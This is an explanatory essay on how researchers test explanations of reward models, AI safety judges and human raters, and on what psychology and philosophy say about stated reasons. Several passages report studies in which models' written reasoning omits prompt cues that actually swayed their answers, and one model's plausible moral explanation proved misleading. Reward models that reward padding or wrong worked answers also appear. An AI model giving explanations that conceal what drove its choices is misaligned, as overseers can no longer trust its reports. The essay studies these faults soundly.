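Edits can also test why a reward model preferred one particular answer to another. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use GPT-4o to edit both answers along 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o makes the preferred answer worse and the rejected answer better. If an edit reverses the preference, the researchers count that attribute as strongly relevant to the original choice.

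They applied this to three small reward models and ranked the attributes by how often each one reversed a preference. On a collection about harmful requests, two of the models had similar rankings when GPT-4o worsened the preferred answer (correlation 0.68). The third model's ranking correlated only weakly with theirs (0.16 and 0.10), and it responded most to attributes such as harmlessness and sensitivity. Only the third model had been trained on that collection, so the method picked up a known difference.

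Two models can agree on a pair for different reasons. In one example, both preferred an answer that withheld private information about the owner of a phone number. One model reversed its preference after any of five edits, which made the answer less appropriate, sensitive, relevant, assertive or informative. The other, which was trained on harmful requests, reversed only when the answer became less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the first model doesn't recognise the privacy concern and that the second has a more trustworthy basis for its choice. The first conclusion goes too far, since making the answer less sensitive reversed that model's preference too. Reversals also depend on how close the two answers' scores were before the edit, because a model that barely preferred one answer will switch after almost any edit.

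A fixed list of 15 attributes can miss what a reward model responds to. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model propose reasons freely and tests each one with two edits. An editor adds the trait named in the reason to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The researchers then train the language model to prefer reasons that pass both tests. The table shows the range of results on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three reasons per pair.

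| Source of the reasons | Reason predicts the preferred answer | Adding it raises the score | Removing it lowers the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from the fixed list | 72–74% | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 75–79% | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% |
| Trained explainer | 82–92% | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% |

Even for the best explainer, fewer than half of the reasons passed both edits, although 92% correctly predicted which answer the reward model preferred. At least 43% therefore predicted the right answer but failed at least one edit. Prediction is the easier test because the explainer knows which answer won when it writes the reason. If the winner has bullet points and the loser doesn't, "uses bullet points" picks out the winner whether or not the reward model responds to bullet points.

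A reason can pass both edits and still describe a serious fault in the rater. One reward model compared two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. It preferred the one that showed worked steps and ended in 24 to the one that just stated 4. Removing the worked steps lowered the first answer's score by 3.6 points, and adding steps to the second raised its score by 1.3. "Rewards step-by-step explanation" therefore seems to be a true account of this preference, which did not depend on either answer being correct.

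But a pass doesn't guarantee that the named trait caused the change. In one published example, the editor was supposed to add only a mention of the source to the answer "FM system". It also corrected the plural and added a full stop, giving "According to the statement, FM systems.", and the score rose by 1.2 points. In another, the editor added a question about which type of wave the user meant, but removed an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The score rose by 2.5 points, and some of that may be due to the removal. Two AI judges gave the method's edits average marks above 9 out of 10. He and colleagues don't edit twice, so these side effects remain in the results. The explainer may even learn to name traits whose edits tend to improve the answer by accident, since closely related models did the editing in training and in the final test.

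The researchers also used the explainer to find traits that raise scores without improving answers, such as padding and apparent precision. They then retrained each reward model on pairs in which they had added one of these traits to the worse answer. On a test of resistance to such tricks, one model's score rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same number of ordinary pairs raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the improvement didn't require knowing the traits.

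### Extracting the policy of an AI judge

These methods explain one comparison at a time, although their results can be pooled. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues at IBM (2025) aim for a full set of rules to explain how AI judges label text as harmful or harmless. Their first algorithm, CLoVE, explains single verdicts in three steps.

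1. **Proposing.** A separate language model writes arguments for each possible verdict and condenses them into concepts, such as "violent language".
2. **Finding the important words.** A standard method called LIME removes different words from the text, records how the judge's output changes, and picks out the words whose removal matters most.
3. **Checking.** A language model decides whether those words support each concept, and CLoVE drops the concepts they don't support.

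One judge wrongly labelled a cooking question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. CLoVE's explanation gives "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery" as the reasons for this label, and "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry" as the reasons against it.

The second algorithm, GloVE, merges many such explanations. It groups similar concepts, has a language model propose labels for each group, and uses a fact-checking program to choose the label that the most concepts in the group imply. After several rounds, it turns the remaining concepts into rules of the form "harmful if X, despite Y".

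The paper describes the concepts as causally sufficient to change the verdict, but the procedure tests only the effect of particular words. No one removes the distressing imagery from the question about fish and asks the judge again. Removing "cut off" may change the verdict for several reasons, and only a language model's opinion links those words to "distressing imagery".

The next table shows how often the rules agreed with two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. The baseline, GELPE, is a decision tree built from important words instead of concepts.

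| Collection | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: baseline | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

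GloVE's fidelity ranges from 57% to 98%. It clearly beat the baseline on the first judge, with one tie. On the second judge, it was ahead on only one collection and behind on five.

The highest figures are the least informative because always giving the same answer would score about as well. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so always answering "harmful" would match almost every verdict of a competent judge.

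For the more mixed collections, the published results allow a rough comparison between GloVE and always answering "harmless". On XSTest, the baseline agreed with LlamaGuard 63% of the time but found hardly any of the texts that LlamaGuard called harmful. Its F1 score, which measures success on those texts from 0 to 1, was only 0.08. These figures imply that LlamaGuard called at least 61% of the collection harmless, so "always harmless" would do slightly better than GloVE's 60%. On OpenAIMod, a version of GloVE without the fact-checking step had 73% agreement and an F1 score of 0. It must have missed every harmful verdict, so "always harmless" would match at least 73%, compared with GloVE's 57%. These estimates are tentative because some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent with one another, but they suggest that GloVE's rules describe LlamaGuard poorly on the collections that are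 hardest to predict.

Gajcin and colleagues also surrounded 100 texts from OpenAIMod with unrelated material. The accuracy of the judge, Granite Guardian, fell by 29 points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by 4. They count this as robustness in the rules' favour, which it would be if the rules were meant to replace the judge. But it is a fault in an explanation of the judge, because irrelevant text evidently affects the judge and the rules don't predict that. If the rules and the judge were about equally accurate on the original texts, as they were on the full collection, they must have disagreed on at least 30% of the edited texts, compared with about 17% before the edits.

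In a user study, 18 IBM staff read either GloVE's rules or the baseline's and predicted a judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and the others 58%, a difference well within chance. No group made predictions without rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful, but those ratings reflect how plausible the rules seemed more than how faithfully they described the judge's behaviour.

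### True reasons that don't reverse the verdict

Tests that change one feature at a time can miss reasons for a rater's judgement. The rater who decided whether answers were fit to publish rejected any answer with an error, and accepted an error-free answer if it had either a source or an example. Suppose an answer has an error and neither a source nor an example. Correcting the error alone won't get it accepted, and neither will adding a source alone. An experimenter who tried only single changes would conclude that neither fault matters, although each is enough for rejection.

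The same structure causes trouble for anyone who acts on an explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Their assets exceed the limit and they own a suitable home, either of which rules them out. A language model given the rules and the application explained only that the assets were too high. This was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused because of the home.

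Arunkumar applies an exact test to explanations of refusals under seven systems of written rules, which cover food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. A language model first lists the facts that each explanation cites as reasons. A program then checks whether changing only those facts could turn the refusal into an approval. The request must also stay the same, since advice to request another kind of grant doesn't help a student who was refused the first. The explanation fails if no such change exists.

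When several reasons each suffice for a refusal, an explanation passes only if it cites at least one changeable fact from each reason. Citing a single reason is therefore enough only if that reason shares a changeable fact with each of the others. In six of the seven systems, citing any single true reason would have failed for 95% to 100% of the refusals with two or more reasons.

Twenty language models explained the refusals. On cases with several reasons, 37% of the explanations that fully cited a true reason still failed the test. The five leading commercial models passed in 92% to 99% of these cases and the smallest open models in 23% to 70%. The leading models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more reasons. Asking 14 open models for every rule that caused the refusal raised their pass rates by 14 to 61 percentage points.

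The standard for passing is also lenient, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it doesn't recommend that change. When three of the smaller open models were asked to tell people specifically what to change, following their advice exactly led to approval for only 17% to 21% of explanations.

Three AI judges rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5. The marks were high partly because most explanations did cite a true reason. The judges were also lenient, giving explanations that cited a true reason hardly higher marks than those that didn't. The correctness marks separated explanations that passed the exact test from those that failed little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62. The judges also rated whether changing the facts an explanation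 named would get the request approved. These ratings separated passes from failures better, with an AUC of 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B and only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

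## What raters say about their own reasons

Analysts need specially written pairs to show that the rater of the hundred pairs goes by length rather than by facts. To avoid that work, an analyst might ask the rater, who might reply, "I go for the more informative answer." This is Rule B, and the rater may sincerely believe it. The reply has fair fidelity and high plausibility, but it has no process faithfulness because the rater is actually choosing by length.

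Asking raters for their reasons uses up no labels, though, so the analyst can use all of them to test the reasons given. How often those reasons would pass depends on whether raters know why they choose, and psychologists have argued about that for half a century.

### Clothes, faces and jam

In one experiment, passers-by picked the best-quality article from a row of clothing. They chose the rightmost one roughly four times as often as the leftmost, although the researchers had randomised the order. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, they gave all sorts of reasons for their choices, but nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

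Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded from this and many other studies that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people consult a theory about what usually causes such a response, much as an onlooker would. Their reports will be right if the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and wrong otherwise. If this applies to people who compare chatbot answers, they should report a preference for accuracy fairly well but rarely mention a preference for whichever answer came first. Length and formatting are easy to notice, but few people would consider them good reasons for a preference, so reports about them should often be wrong.

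Much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns attitudes rather than choices. In one experiment they describe, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they were free to refuse, and their opinion then moved towards the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A control group easily remembered its old opinions. Nisbett and Wilson also asked researchers in the field how well changes in behaviour had correlated with what participants said about themselves. Only three still had the data and could supply the correlations, which were all close to zero. Three replies are a small and possibly unusual sample. Failing to notice that an opinion has changed is also not quite the same as misreporting why one picked an item from a row.

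The shoppers' denials may also have been right more often than the experiment suggests. Suppose shoppers pick the rightmost of four articles 40% of the time, but would pick it 25% of the time if position had no effect. Position may then have decided the choice for only 15 of every 40 people who picked it, while the other 25 would have picked it anyway. We can tell from the experiment that some denials were false, but not which ones.

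Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. They also found unsuitable statistical tests in several of the supporting studies, and a reanalysis of one pointed to the opposite conclusion. They wanted researchers to ask when people have access to their reasons. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) has argued that sceptics misread the clothing experiment because they mistake what introspection is about. On one view, a shopper can report quite accurately that she compared the fabrics, and be unaware only of what made one seem better. That partly defends introspection, but it doesn't help an auditor, who needs to know whether the fabric's position affected her choice.

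In another kind of experiment, researchers ask people to explain a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, had people choose the more attractive of two faces. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, a researcher showed each participant two photographs of young women whom an independent group had found equally attractive, and in some trials covertly swapped the photographs after the choice. Participants often failed to notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. The BPS Research Digest reported that these explanations were no less emotional, detailed or confident than explanations of real choices, and that later interviews suggested participants had not simply been too polite to mention the swap.

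If the faces were equally attractive, many of the choices may have been nearly arbitrary, and people may quickly forget an arbitrary choice. That explanation is weaker for *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), in which shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked shoppers to sample their choice again while explaining it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the pair was cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

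Choice blindness shows that people can produce a convincing reason for a choice by looking at (or tasting) whatever they think they chose. It doesn't show that their reasons are false when nobody has switched anything. Someone justifying a preference label can produce a reason in the same way, because the chosen answer is on the screen and almost any answer has something good in it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) connected the effect with the 1977 article and complained that no experimental programme had followed it up, although it was among the most cited articles on consciousness.

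### Stated and fitted weights

Policy capturing offers a more exact check. It fits weights to a judge's ratings, which can then be compared with the weights the judge reports, for example by dividing 100 points among the cues. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such comparisons in 1971. Judges tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how far they relied on a few major ones. They believed their policies were more complicated than was necessary to fit their ratings with a regression.

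But fitted weights can also misdescribe a judge, especially when cues overlap, so some of the disagreement may come from the fit. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out that early studies of such choices assumed that everyone weighs every attribute and adds up the results. In their own data, only 40% of people did. Someone who uses only one attribute, and says so, could look badly mistaken in an analysis that fits the wrong kind of policy.

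Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with each option described in a table of nine attributes. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said how well each one described what they had done:

- going by a single attribute
- giving every attribute that matters the same weight
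- noting only which option is better on each attribute, and not by how much

The researchers then fitted several models to each person's choices, with and without the shortcuts, and compared the best-fitting model with the person's account. For two of the studies, they also recruited observers, who each saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's policy accurately.

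| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | – | about 0.32 |
| People who named the right combination of shortcuts (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

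People knew their weights well, and much better than decision scientists expected. Of the 147 scientists who predicted the result for homes, only three guessed a correlation as high as 0.80, and the average guess was 0.44. Senior academics guessed lowest, averaging 0.32. People were less accurate about their method. More than half named the wrong combination of shortcuts, and the scientists' average guess for this result was almost exactly right.

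The observers had much the same task as a language model that reads a rater's labels and proposes rules to explain them. They reached 0.63 for homes, so much of a person's policy can be worked out from the choices alone. The participants still did better, even without a bonus for accuracy, so asking them added information that the observers had not extracted from the labels. That information need not have come from introspection, because a person may know from past experience that she hates small homes and repeat this without having watched herself choose. Morris and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, but they accept that their data don't exclude it.

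A smaller test of food choices seems to contradict these results, but it may have included too few choices per person to measure what mattered to them. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% put first the attribute that their choices suggested mattered most, compared with the 11% expected from picking at random. Twenty-seven choices give a poor estimate of how much each of nine attributes matters to a person. Morris and colleagues asked for 100 choices because simulations had shown that they needed that many to measure an individual's policy. If the top attribute estimated from someone's choices is little better than a guess, even a perfectly accurate report would rarely match it.

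### Why the tasks give different answers

Morris and colleagues made it easier for participants to identify their own reasons. The table listed every attribute that could matter, so participants only had to rate reasons that the researchers supplied. A shopper choosing from a row of clothing had to think of position unprompted, and then believe that it had affected the choice. All the attributes in the table were also respectable reasons for renting a home. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, though not that anyone would ask them about it. They also described a policy they had followed over a hundred choices, whereas participants in the jam study had to explain a single choice.

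The position of the options might also have influenced people here. Morris and colleagues randomised the order, which kept position from distorting the weights, but they didn't ask people about it. Their results are therefore compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that people report noticeable and plausible influences correctly. But Nisbett and Wilson thought that even correct reports come from general theories about causes. People's advantage over observers counts against this, since the observers had access to the same theories.

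But plausibility doesn't explain everything. In 2006 Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser tested three moral principles with pairs of dilemmas that differed in only one respect. People generally judged harm worse when someone caused it by acting rather than by failing to act, when it was intended rather than a foreseen side effect, and when it involved physical contact. When asked to justify the difference between their two judgements, most could state the principle about action, but most could not state the one about intention. Philosophers have defended the intention principle for centuries, so people had no reason to be ashamed of it, and they seem to have applied it without being able to put it into words.

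Comparing two chatbot answers is more like judging these dilemmas, or choosing from the row of clothing, than like comparing the homes in the tables. Some features that affect the choice, such as headings, may not occur to the rater as reasons. Morris and colleagues suggest that influences may be harder to notice when nobody presents them explicitly. A sensible analyst would trust what raters say about accuracy or relevance more than their denials that length or order influenced them.

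### Written reasons and discovered features

Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset wrote down why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues checked whether these explanations matched the features they had found without using the explanations or the raters' choices. For each of 5,000 pairs, a language model read the rater's explanation and judged whether it matched any of the pair's four active features, those on which the two answers clearly differed. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when it used four random inactive features instead. If the four features had equal and independent chances of matching, an active feature matched about 21% of explanations and an inactive one about 10%.

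The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison is an easy test. An inactive feature describes a difference that the two answers don't have. If neither answer contains emojis, nobody will give emojis as a reason, whatever decided the choice. A rater who invents a reason by looking at the two answers will usually mention something that differs between them, so the reason will tend to match the active features. The rater of the hundred pairs could write "more informative" every time, and this would match a feature for the number of facts in 90 pairs, although facts have no effect on this rater's choices. A stricter control would use features that are active in the pair but don't help to predict choices anywhere in the dataset.

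The 33.3% is high for features largely absent from the pair. Either the language model matched too loosely or many of the features are so general that they fit almost any explanation. The 39.6% of explanations that matched no active feature don't count heavily against the features because, as Movva and colleagues note, the explanations were often brief and people struggle to describe their reasoning. The result is decent evidence that the features capture differences people notice and mention, but much weaker evidence that those differences produced the choices.

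### Models with planted weights

Researchers can train an AI rater to choose for reasons they have set, then check whether it reports those reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat or Thor a refrigerator. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not guess his tastes from common sense. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

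The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and a regression on those choices estimated the weights they were using. The estimated weights correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. These conversations contained no choices, so the models couldn't infer the weights from what they had chosen.

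| Stated weights compared with those in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Characters without planted weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Characters without planted weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

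The original models' correlations were near zero, so guessing can't explain the accuracy. Suppose someone used the stated weights as rules to predict the model's choices. If the attributes vary independently and by similar amounts, weights that correlate 0.54 with the real ones would pick the same option as the model about 68% of the time, and weights that correlate 0.74 would do so about 77% of the time. The untrained reports are informative but would make a mediocre rule set.

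In the second round of training, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The last two rows of the table make it less likely that the models improved only at reporting planted weights, because those rows cover new characters whose preferences the models had to supply from their own general knowledge. Training a model to choose in a certain way could still also train it to describe itself that way, without any introspection. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test for introspection.

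They also note that the trained models come close to the best human result, a correlation of about 0.80. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the human figure is an average of separate correlations for each person, while the models' correlations pool the attributes of all the characters. Both models date from 2024, and several generations have followed them.

### Hidden cues and altered questions

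Plunkett and colleagues asked what models can report on request. Other researchers have tested whether models mention an influence unprompted, including Turpin and colleagues in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and Chen and colleagues in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Both teams added a cue to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer. For instance, the correct answer to every worked example might be option A. If the model then switches to A, its written reasoning should mention the pattern. Both teams found that it often doesn't, and that the model argues for the answer on other grounds, rather like the shoppers who praised the rightmost article.

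The test works only on models that fall for the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that newer models seldom do, so the test has fewer and fewer cases to measure. They propose another test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model reads a description of a patient and gives a diagnosis with an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then reads about a slightly different patient and guesses the first model's diagnosis, once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called the gain, is the completeness measure with the noise ceiling set to 100%. If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 points of error, and the gain is 33%.

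Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven collections, covering health, business and moral dilemmas. The altered case in each pair was a real entry from the same collection that differed from the original in at most two features. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were recent when the study appeared but have since been overtaken by newer generations.

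Part of the remaining error comes from the models' own inconsistency. For two of them, the researchers repeated the questions and worked out the largest gain that any explanation could have achieved. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved a gain of 36% out of a possible 78%, and Gemma 3 27B's achieved 35% out of a possible 91%. These are 46% and 38% of the possible gain, respectively. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes more generally that a model's answer and its explanation can both change from run to run, so a single run can't show whether its explanations are faithful.

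An explanation might help a predictor simply because it is a sensible argument for the answer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
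| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than an outsider's in every family, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge. The advantage was small, because an outsider's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of the gain did not depend on private knowledge. The participants who rented homes had a considerably larger advantage over their observers, but those observers had a different task, since they worked from a hundred choices and had to state weights.

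For each model whose rate the paper reports, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It went straight on, explaining that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The explanation was plausible, and only the second case showed that it was misleading. But the explanations didn't generally seem to conceal prejudice. In predictions of people's income, misleading explanations were more common when the altered case changed someone's education or occupation, and no more common when it changed their race, sex or age.

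Explanations helped least with the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. That is discouraging for anyone interested in preference judgements, because the dilemmas were the only one of the seven collections about what the model would choose rather than what was true. None of the seven involved comparing two texts, so the gain from an AI judge's explanations could be higher or lower.

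*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that such explanations helped people as well as AI judges predict a model's answers to altered questions, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Without an explanation, predictors tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, most of all when the original answer was wrong, so part of the benefit may come from making predictors reconsider.

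A harder task for a model is to state what would change its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit a text so that their own answer should reverse, then runs them on the edited version to check whether it does. It also measures how small the edit is and whether it changes the words that people consider relevant. If an AI judge gives an answer's sources as its reason for preferring it, the judge could be tested the same way by having it remove the sources and judge again, although the side effects of editing would still be a problem.

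### What can be checked in a model and not in a person

An analyst can ask a model for its verdict in one conversation and its reasons in another, so that the model can't just derive its reasons from the verdict. A person remembers the choice when interviewed, and may also want to appear consistent. The analyst can also show a model the same pair a hundred times, asking for reasons before the verdict, after it or not at all, to test whether the request changes the choice. A person who has explained a choice can't make it again as if they had never explained it. Nobody can plant a known set of weights in a person. The nearest equivalent is to secretly swap the photograph or jam that the person chose, which can show that a stated reason is false but can't confirm a true one.

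Plunkett and colleagues could correct the models' reports by retraining because they knew the planted weights. The preferences that an AI judge picked up in its ordinary training can only be checked against weights fitted to its choices by regression. Training the judge to agree with those weights would teach it to repeat the regression's results, including its mistakes.

Raters also cannot vouch for the accuracy of their own reports. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as introspective were no more accurate than the rest. Models may do slightly better, since Mayne and colleagues found in early experiments that explanations helped predictors more when the model had expressed more confidence in its answer. But a model that explains a diagnosis well may still give a misleading explanation of a moral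 choice, and the only way to find out is to check the explanation against further choices.

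## Philosophical arguments about putting judgement into rules

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls (1951) looked for rules that would account for people's moral judgements without relying on the reasons people gave for them. These judgements are much like preference labels. Each one puts one person's interest ahead of another's, given the facts of the case, without a stated reason. Rawls wanted an "explication" of these judgements, a set of principles that any competent person could deliberately apply to the same cases and reach the same verdict in each.

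Rawls counts only the judgements of "competent judges". A competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, will reconsider an opinion given new evidence, tries to allow for personal biases, and can imagine other people's interests as vividly as if they were the judge's own. Rawls does not require judges to accept any particular principles, because he later treats their agreement with a principle as a reason to accept it. That reasoning would be circular if he had chosen them for agreeing.

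The judgements must also meet conditions. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, must have heard all sides, and must feel certain. The case must be a real and fairly ordinary conflict, and competent judges must generally give the same verdict on similar cases at different times. The judge must also not consciously apply ethical principles to reach the verdict, because such a verdict can't fairly test those principles. This last condition would exclude many preference labels, since paid raters work from detailed instructions. Rawls needs it because he hopes to justify the principles, whereas an analyst who only wants to explain the labels would be glad to recover the instructions from them.

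Requiring stable verdicts works like a retest, and it makes principles appear to fit a person's judgements better than they do. The rater of the hundred pairs picks the longer answer 80% of the time. If an analyst showed every pair five times and kept only those with five identical verdicts, about a third would remain, and the rater would have chosen the longer answer in 99.9% of them. "Prefer the longer answer" would look like an almost perfect explication of this rater's judgements, although it matches only 80% of the individual choices.

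Rawls requires an explication to match the judgements (fidelity), but not to describe what actually causes them (process faithfulness). It is enough that someone who consciously adopted the principles would reach the same verdicts. Hoffman said something close to this about his formulas for clinicians nine years later. Rawls also wants the principles to be in ordinary language and few in number, since a separate principle for each case would gain nothing. He doesn't claim that such principles exist, and thinks the way to find out is to produce an explication and test it. He expects success only in limited areas at first.

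### Kindness and the frightened patient

Someone who doubts that such principles can be found may mean that no rules match the judge's verdicts, that some rules match them but none are short, or that no one can put the rules into words. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues against the idea that a good person's judgement comes from knowing general principles, using kindness as his example.

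1. A kind person reliably recognises what kindness requires in each situation.
2. This takes more than a tendency to spare people's feelings, because someone's rights sometimes matter more, and a kind person can tell when they do.
3. If a code contained this knowledge, each verdict would follow from a general principle and the facts of the case.
4. However carefully someone wrote the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike its own author as wrong, even though the author had not changed her mind.
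5. Therefore no code contains what the kind person knows.

Suppose a hospital wants written rules for comparing answers to patients' questions, and the author begins with "prefer the more detailed answer". A woman waiting for test results asks what a word in her letter means. One answer explains the word in two sentences and gives a nurse's telephone number. The other adds four paragraphs about rare complications and survival rates. A good rater picks the short answer, so the author adds "unless the patient is frightened". The next frightened patient has to decide tonight whether his symptoms are an emergency and needs the full list of warning signs, so the author makes an exception for urgent decisions. A third patient is frightened and has nothing to decide, but she writes that vague answers make her imagine something worse.

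These failures make the fourth premise believable but do not prove it, because all three drafts were incomplete and the next one might hold. McDowell offers little direct argument for the premise. He thinks codification should look implausible to anyone without a prejudice in its favour, and he cites Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. He mostly explains why people resist the premise.

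The author could also drop the exceptions and write "prefer the answer that this patient can best use". That rule is short and handles all three patients. But McDowell's premise is about rules that can be applied mechanically, and applying this one requires already knowing a good deal about patients. Like "choose the better answer", it leaves most of the judgement to the reader. McDowell's claim is therefore that no rule would let someone without the kind person's sensitivity always get the right answer.

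He doesn't estimate how often a good code would fail. A code that gave the wrong verdict in one case in a hundred would confirm his premise and still have 99% fidelity, far more than the extracted rule sets achieved on held-out human preferences. His argument also concerns people who judge well, so it is compatible with a four-word rule completely describing a rater who always picks the longer answer.

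McDowell also objects to any fixed ranking of concerns. Someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend acts out of concern for the friend, but other concerns might also have applied that evening, such as a promise to the host. He thinks no ranking drawn up in advance could settle every such conflict. Instead, the person sees one fact as the one that matters in that situation. A ranking fitted to the person's choices might predict most of them, but on McDowell's account it would misdescribe how the person made them.

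### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, which in its boldest form denies that there are any defensible moral principles. *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two kinds of principle. Under an absolute principle, every action of a certain type is wrong, whatever else can be said for it. Under a contributory principle, a feature always counts against an action, but other features may outweigh it. Rules combined by weighted sum or majority vote are contributory. In a majority vote, "prefer the more detailed answer" always counts as a vote for the more detailed answer, though other rules may outvote it.

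Dancy's case against contributory principles starts outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if the observer has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The appearance now supports the opposite conclusion, rather than being outweighed by other reasons. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour if the point is to protest against the law it breaks. Dancy sees no grounds for thinking that moral reasons behave differently, especially as nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral. He concludes more cautiously that some features may always count the same way, but moral thought doesn't depend on such features.

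The frightened woman's case has two possible explanations. Detail may still count in favour of the longer answer but be outweighed by the distress that answer causes, or detail itself may count against an answer to someone in her state. An experimenter could test this with two equally calm answers, one of which has more detail about where to park and what to bring. If the rater prefers the more detailed answer, detail still counts in its favour, and a weighted sum with separate weights for detail and distress is enough. If the rater prefers the shorter answer, the sum also needs a term for the combination of detail and fear.

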